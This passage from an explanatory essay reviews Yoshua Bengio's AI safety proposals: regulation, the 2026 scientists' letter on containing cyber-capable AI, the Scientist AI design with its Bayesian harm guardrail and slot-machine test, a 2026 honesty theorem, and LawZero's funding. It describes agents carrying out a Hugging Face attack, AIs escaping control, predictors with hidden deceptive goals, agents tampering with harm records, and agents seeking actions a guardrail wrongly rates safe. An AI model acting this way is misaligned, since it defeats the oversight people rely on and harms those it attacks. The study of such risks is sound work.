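Abecassis and colleagues were more optimistic about talent. They counted 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone who left long ago for an American university or company, so it measures researchers' ties to those countries rather than how many would move back.

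The biggest change was in purpose. In 2023 Bengio worried that economic and military ambitions would distract the laboratories from safety. The Blueprint lists economic competitiveness and stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members. This doesn't strictly contradict the old ban, because the partnership could strengthen its members without dominating anyone, but it invites the kind of government pressure that the ban was meant to guard against. The Blueprint also calls for fast decisions and considerable freedom for the partnership's leaders. This would help the partnership keep up with companies but leave less time for multilateral checks.

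The membership had also changed. In 2023 Bengio asked the United States to take a leading role in protecting humanity, and Five Eyes would have included it. The bridge powers are countries caught between the United States and China, although according to the notes they would in practice need American-designed chips.

Bengio put more emphasis on the whole world's interests in his next major policy essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025). He identified three new kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors causing destructive chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and rogue AIs escaping control. He argued that societies could flourish only if they managed AI as a global public good. He had also said that markets and geopolitical rivalry alone should not decide how AI develops, in a talk summarized in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN's telecommunications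 agency (ITU, 2025).

A partnership that gives its members' industries privileged access is closer to a private club than a global public good. Abecassis and colleagues partly answered this objection by arguing that countries with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold AI from everyone else. But releasing powerful models to everyone would also help the weak actors Bengio feared. His two positions fit together best if "public good" means shared control and widely shared benefits, with access to the most dangerous systems still limited.

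### A return to regulation

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio concentrated on rules for AI developers. He wanted them to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy, and to report all security incidents. Governments would license the most advanced AI, as they already do for medicines and aviation, and require liability insurance. He also called for joint work on AI that is safe by design, backed by international agreements, but did not propose a network of defensive laboratories.

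The audience may partly explain the omission, since China and Russia are permanent members of the Council and would have been hard to persuade to support a coalition of democracies. Another likely reason is that the agents that had caused so much trouble that summer belonged to leading companies, which governments can license and inspect, whereas the 2023 network was designed largely to deal with developers beyond the reach of the law.

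On October 13, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wanted an international body to oversee standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry of serious security incidents that should eventually become public. They thought voluntary commitments were inadequate. A month earlier, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism.

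The signatories also wanted developers to act immediately. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quoted their call for "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping", which means testing a model in a closed environment with no internet connection. This is much more modest and practical than asking for an AI that can defeat other AIs. It protects people when developers know their systems are dangerous and follow the rules, but it does little about a criminal group or government that ignores those rules.

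LeCun did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. Even if he is right, the letter still makes sense, because better containment is a good response to engineering failures. A registry would also be useful, since prompt reports to a common body might have helped OpenAI trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents sooner.

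It is less clear that the body could make anyone comply. Standards and a registry do not by themselves give it the power to inspect a company or stop a test, and a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Governments disagreed about whether anything new was needed. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated an international "technology stability board", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). It would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include a system for reporting incidents. The board would go further than the scientists' registry, but both would leave others to build defenses.

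## Building an AI safe enough to defend people

Bengio wanted the laboratories he proposed to build defensive AI, but in 2023 he admitted that nobody knew how to build one that was guaranteed not to go rogue. He had already outlined an answer in May of that year. *AI Scientists* argued that people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI without solving alignment if they built systems that explain the world but do not act in it.

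Bengio modeled the system on a theoretical physicist who reads everything but never runs experiments. One neural network, the "AI Scientist", would propose theories that fit the data. A second, the "AI Agent", would learn from the first to answer questions. Bengio called it an agent because anyone could ask it how to reach a goal and then follow its advice. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI because "it has no goal and it does not plan."

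But an AI that only writes theories cannot check whether another AI's next action is dangerous. Bengio therefore includes the question-answering part in his later design and tries to make it safe too.

### How Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out a research plan for what they now called Scientist AI. They divided agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and "affordances" (the actions open to a system). They argued that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of control. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

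The AI would have two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate theories of cause and effect, giving more weight to those that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description roughly halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about 1,000. The inference machine would answer questions by taking a weighted average over the theories. If two equally good theories give different answers about whether a drug is safe, the machine's answer should be uncertain. Ordinary training can instead produce a network that relies on one of the theories and gives a confident answer without good reason.

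Bengio and his coauthors illustrated the division of labor with the game of Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Similarly, an AI might need fairly little real data to work out how the world behaves, and could then generate practice examples for the inference machine. This is still mostly a hope, since according to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialized fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

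The design also separates what people write from what is true. A chatbot learns to continue text as a person would, so it may pick up human errors, lies and perhaps a drive to survive. If Scientist AI read the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record only that someone had written it. It would separately estimate whether the sentence is true and consider other reasons the author might have written it. In principle, this would let it predict what a liar will do without learning to lie itself.

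Scientist AI could help with research in medicine and other sciences, and it could check the actions of other AIs. But Bengio and colleagues also wrote that humanity may need a safe superintelligent *agent* to defend itself against a rogue one. They hoped Scientist AI would help people find out whether such an agent is possible. Using an ordinary AI agent for this research would be risky, because it might put a hidden flaw into the design. Scientist AI is only a first step toward the strongest defender Bengio had in mind.

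### The guardrail rule

A guardrail is a separate system that blocks an AI's proposed action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. In the simplest version, the guardrail blocks an action if

P(harm | situation, action, data) > C,

where C is a limit that people choose. Bengio had already suggested this rule in the May 2023 post, with a "tiny" limit for major harm.

This probability is an average, so it can hide a serious warning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compared the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, without knowing which one. If the members vote, the one who is right may be outvoted. Listening only to the most worried member would be safer, but some members' theories are far less plausible than others.

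Their cautious rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts. The guardrail then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product, rather than an average across theories.

Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and gives an action a 0.001 chance of causing harm, while a rival has a weight of 0.1 and gives it a 0.4 chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.041, so a limit of 0.05 would allow the action. Under the cautious rule, the guardrail uses the harm probability from the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.0009 and 0.04, so it uses the rival's figure of 0.4 and blocks the action. With these harm probabilities, the average exceeds the limit only if the rival's weight is above about 0.12, while the cautious rule blocks the action once that weight exceeds about 0.0025.

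Bengio and his coauthors proved that, with enough data, the cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the data are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. It doesn't give the amount of data needed.

For a changing world, they proposed using a shortlist of theories. A theory is included if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list.

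| Rule | Harm estimate in the example | Decision with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.041 | Allow |
| Largest product of weight and harm | 0.4 | Block |
| Shortlist with α = 0.05 | 0.4 | Block |
| Shortlist with α = 0.2 | 0.001 | Allow |

The shortlist also has a guarantee, but meeting it can make the guardrail overly cautious. To be 95% sure that the guardrail never underestimates the danger, α must be less than 0.05 times the true theory's starting weight. If that weight was one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million. A threshold that low could admit a great many theories, and almost any action may count as dangerous under some of them.

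### A test with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and three of his coauthors on the 2024 paper now list LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, among their affiliations on it. The paper includes a small experiment in which a simulated agent played a slot machine with ten levers, whose average payouts depended on a hidden pattern with 1,024 possibilities. The agent played for large payouts, but any payout above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game. The researchers compared guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

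With a low limit, averaging over the theories prevented all explosions, but with higher limits the machine often blew up. When the shortlist's α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. In between, the shortlist did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the theories. The rule based on the largest product was also very conservative, though it assumes independent data and the game's data were not independent.

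The cautious rules have the stronger theoretical case, but they did not clearly beat plain averaging, even in a game where a computer could include every theory in an exact calculation.

The experiment also shows how small the limit has to be. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit, C, was 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of blowing up the machine. If each of the roughly 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident had carried the maximum risk allowed, keeping the total risk below 1% would have required a limit of about one in seven million. Estimating such small probabilities accurately is much harder than telling 0.001 from 0.4.

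### Defining harm and facing the unfamiliar

To apply the rule, the guardrail needs a definition of harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the 2024 paper, Bengio wrote that having people label enough examples seemed impractical. He suggested describing harm in ordinary language and letting the AI assign probabilities to different interpretations. An action would be suspect if it looked harmful under any reasonable interpretation. This is a sensible way to handle vague instructions, but he listed it among the open problems.

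A guardrail might also learn the wrong theory from its data. As long as every harm gets recorded, "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions when an agent tampers with the records. Bengio and colleagues replied that a long enough shortlist of theories will probably contain both. If people have also defined tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

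New situations are a more basic problem. The guarantees fail if the true theory is missing from the candidates, and even if it is included, a neural network can only approximate the calculation. An agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and his coauthors proposed using a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain, spending more computing time on difficult cases, and refusing requests that rest on nearly impossible assumptions. They expected the approximation to improve with more computing power. But computing power can't make up for missing evidence, so a guardrail with too little information about a new kind of pathogen may still give the wrong answer.

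Forum readers raised a related concern. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether developers can enforce the conditions of such guarantees independently, or must first assume the safety they want to establish. In a forum post sharing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the writer agreed that the harm estimates probably depend on solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it actually takes to be true.

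### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues tried to show that the predictor at the center of Scientist AI would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. Its training would use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. This training would give the predictor no reason to prefer one future over another, even though it could forecast the effects of its own answers.

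The main theorem concerns the many possible predictors that training could produce. Consider all those that are equally far from the correct probabilities, and find the share that is dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of accuracy, before training favors some predictors over others. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R.

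If R were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his coauthors expect R to be tiny because a predictor with a harmful plan would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They expect C_bad to be small because training doesn't reward carrying out such a plan.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on two numbers that nobody has measured for a real system. Dangerous predictors may also be less rare than the argument assumes. To predict clever, deceptive people, a network has to learn a good deal about planning and deception, and it might start using those skills itself. The paper's reply is that even a hidden planner would have to make coordinated errors, which training doesn't encourage. That makes the danger less likely but doesn't establish its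 probability.

The problem of hidden knowledge also remains partly unsolved. The predictor would explain difficult answers in plain-language statements and estimate the probability of each statement, so people could inspect its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues admitted a network might still have beliefs it cannot express this way.

Predictions that influence events cause a separate difficulty. A forecast that a candidate will win may help the candidate win, so more than one forecast could turn out to be correct. The 2025 paper suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effect of releasing each possible forecast, and separate software chooses among them under rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also leaves the problem to that outer software, and aims for a method of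 choosing that allows no discretion.

The paper's theorem has exclusions that matter a great deal for defense against rogue AI. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or attacks that use deceptive questions. A rogue AI would probably try to deceive any system guarding against it. The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time, but Bengio's 2023 network would have had several laboratories running powerful systems. The paper gives requirements for turning raw text into the special training data, but no finished algorithm for doing it.

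### Predictors that become agents

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and telling it the result. They proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger, but said that security measures and laws would also be needed.

A guardrail helps only if the user has to run it. In a talk published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed out that people can remove the safety conditions from an openly released model by deleting lines of code. They could remove a guardrail the same way. A commenter on *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* thought the idea was still worth promoting if it could prevent accidents, since stopping malicious people is a very different problem. That is a fair way to judge it,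 because Scientist AI could make a careful laboratory much safer while doing little to stop a terrorist group with its own copy.

Even careful laboratories might not want a system that only answers questions, because people would have to do the rest of the work. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his coauthors accepted that competition favors agents and saw global coordination as the only solution. They hoped governments would agree to limits more easily if safer systems could provide most of the benefits.

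The guardrail is a more practical answer because a company could keep its agents, and the only drawbacks would be running the checks and losing the blocked actions. Bengio emphasized this use in a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, proposing monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. The 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models for this purpose in the short term. Even an imperfect guardrail might have stopped some of the Hugging Face attack, since METR found that some agents recognized the attack was outside their task.

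According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so its developers have to keep up with the leading companies. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with other, partly independent checks. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the risks, and other controls could catch any it missed. This is good advice, particularly while nobody knows how accurate the predictor will be.

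### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. McIntyre (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, reported that it had about US$30 million from funders including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A Gates Foundation grant later helped bring the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

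In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). That month, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 employees. The Logic reported a staff of roughly 40 in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

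On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAN$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

The full amount, a little over US$200 million, is a huge increase for LawZero but small beside the budgets of leading AI companies. It is less than half of what the 2025 Blueprint estimated a single leading training run would cost that year. LawZero can save money by adapting existing models, and Scientist AI may need less data. Without these savings, LawZero will struggle to build a guardrail as capable as the strongest agents.

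LawZero meets some of the criteria in Bengio's 2023 proposal:

| 2023 proposal | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit devoted only to defending humanity | Nonprofit working on AI safety and scientific discovery |
| Mostly public money | Began with philanthropy; governments have now committed far more |
| Several democracies | Funding from Canada and Germany |
| Several independent laboratories | One organization, based in Montreal with a Berlin office planned |
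| Much of the research kept secret | Open publication of major safety papers |
| Countermeasures against rogue AIs | Mainly AI that is safe by design, and guardrails for agents |

Funding from two governments gives LawZero some protection against pressure from either one. But Canada and Germany also want their alliance to bring economic benefits and reduce their dependence on foreign technology, and Bengio feared in 2023 that goals of this kind would distract from safety. A Berlin office extends LawZero to a second country, but it is not a second independent laboratory.

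LawZero's openness makes sense for its current work. Other researchers can look for mistakes in the safety argument, and companies can adopt a guardrail only if they know how it works. LawZero may have to keep more of its work secret if it starts building defenses that a rogue AI could study.

LawZero differs most from the organization Bengio proposed in the work it does. The World Economic Forum lists LawZero's aims as accelerating scientific discovery, overseeing AI agents, and understanding AI risks and how to avoid them. In Bengio's 2023 formula, a guardrail mainly lowers PC, the probability that someone builds a dangerously misaligned AI by mistake. It does much less to raise PD, the probability that defenses hold once a dangerous AI is loose, because the owner of a rogue AI can leave the guardrail out.

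Scientist AI could still raise PD by helping researchers develop vaccines, find software flaws or predict how an attacker might behave. People could do much of this before an attack, without an AI that acts on its own. A fast-moving cyberattack would be harder to handle this way, since defenders might not have time to approve each response. They would then need a defensive agent, and LawZero's safety theorem does not cover agents.
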